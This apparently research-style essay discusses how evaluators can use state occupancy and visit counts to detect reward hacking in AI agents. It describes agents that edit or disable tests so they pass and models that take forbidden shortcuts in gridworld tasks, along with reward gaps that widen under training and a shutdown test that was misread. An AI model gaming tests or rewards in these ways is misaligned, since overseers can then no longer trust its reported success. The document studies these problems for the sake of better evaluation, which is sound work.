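Suppose an agent has to repair a program until its tests pass. In state A, the tests fail. In state B, the agent has repaired the program, and in state C, it has edited the tests so that they pass anyway. Thousands of different command sequences lead to B or C, but an evaluator can estimate the occupancy measure over these three states by checking the files after every step and counting how often each state occurs. The evaluator then needs trusted rewards for only three states, however many runs there are.

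This works because the state leaves out how the agent got there. If the state is the full history, the states form a tree again, and the KL divergence in occupancy equals the total KL divergence in actions. This holds even when the environment responds at random, because its probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once developers train models on multi-turn conversations and tool use. For KL, they differ only if different histories can lead to the same state. Two agents that word their commands differently but leave the same files behind would then have the same occupancy.

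Recurring states already help in training. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) compares several training algorithms on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO, which compares only complete runs, succeeded on 72.8% of tasks, while GiGPO, which compares actions taken from repeated states, succeeded on 86.1%.

The same work shows that an agent's future is hard to predict from its history. The researchers sampled several next actions from one point in a run and continued the task several times from each. They used the results to check whether a critic, a network that predicts the return, ranked the actions correctly. The critic did worse the further the point was from the end of the task, and far from the end its ranking was close to chance. An evaluator could use this procedure to check an agent's successor features if the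 environment can restart from the middle of a run.

In random environments, the shortcut of filtering stored runs also fails. Suppose a web page loads half the time and the task succeeds only if it does. Every successful run contains a loaded page, but an agent that imitates those runs will still find that the page loads only half the time. Russo warns against confusing the occupancy of successful runs with that of the policy that imitates them, since imitating the actions in those runs does not reproduce the chance events that helped them succeed.

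### Counting visits in gridworlds

In a small grid, an evaluator can count an agent's visits to every state. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of grid tasks for AI safety research into text. The agent sees the grid as characters and chooses a move, and the prompt does not explain the goal. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps for two models from 2025 that were not trained on the tasks.

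| | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat Race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. In one GPT-5-mini run, the agent stepped back and forth between two cells from step 36 onwards, about 28% of a 50-step episode. Visit counts make such a loop easy to spot. But GPT-5-mini also earned much less observed reward than the model that completed laps, so the loop is evidence of poor search as well as of a faulty reward.

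A good hidden reward can be misleading too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on Safe Interruptibility, which tests whether an agent lets people shut it down. Its reasoning shows it mistook the interruption marker for an item to collect and walked into it. The visit counts would be the same if it had understood the marker and accepted the shutdown.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, and the gap between the two rewards widened. The models settled on a strategy that earned some reward before they discovered the safer one. Changing the prompts, assigning credit more finely to individual actions and adding a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

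The rewards in these tasks are written by hand, but the grid is small enough that an evaluator could give every state a trusted label. To test a learned reward, the evaluator could fit a reward model to the labels for some of the states, count how often several agents visit each state, and use those counts to calculate each agent's return under both the learned reward and the trusted labels. Çağatan and Zhao do not run this test, but their environments provide most of what it requires.

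### Hidden state, changing policies and the choice of features

Outside a gridworld, an agent usually sees only part of the environment. A page of test results can look the same whether the agent repaired the program or switched off the failing test in a configuration file. An evaluator who counts states by what the agent saw will treat these two situations as the same state. Evaluators can often avoid this by recording the full contents of the agent's test environment, but that record still omits consequences outside the environment, such as whether an email misled its reader.

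An agent's memory can also make a successor representation with one row per cell inaccurate. Çağatan and Zhao's agents see their last four steps, so they may move differently on two visits to the same cell. The cell's row averages over the histories that lead there, so the value it gives can be wrong for every one of them. Counting visits still gives the correct return, because J = Σ d R holds for any policy. Adding the last four steps to the state fixes the successor representation but creates many more states, each with fewer visits.

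Runs from early in training may contain none of the states where the final policy spends its time. Combining runs from several versions of the policy adds to the difficulty, because the mixture may not behave like any single policy that depends only on the current state. Russo's remedy is to use the full history as the state, which makes the state space a tree again. Counting each version's runs separately is simpler.

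The evaluator must also decide which differences between states matter. In Boat Race, an agent that completes laps in the wrong direction visits the same cells as one that goes the right way, so the evaluator has to count moves as well as cells. For a coding agent, counting changed files would not distinguish repairing the program from editing the tests. The evaluator can check a grouping of runs by drawing several from the same group and giving each a trusted label. If the labels vary widely within a group, no reward based on that grouping can match the trusted reward, and the evaluator needs finer features before comparing returns.
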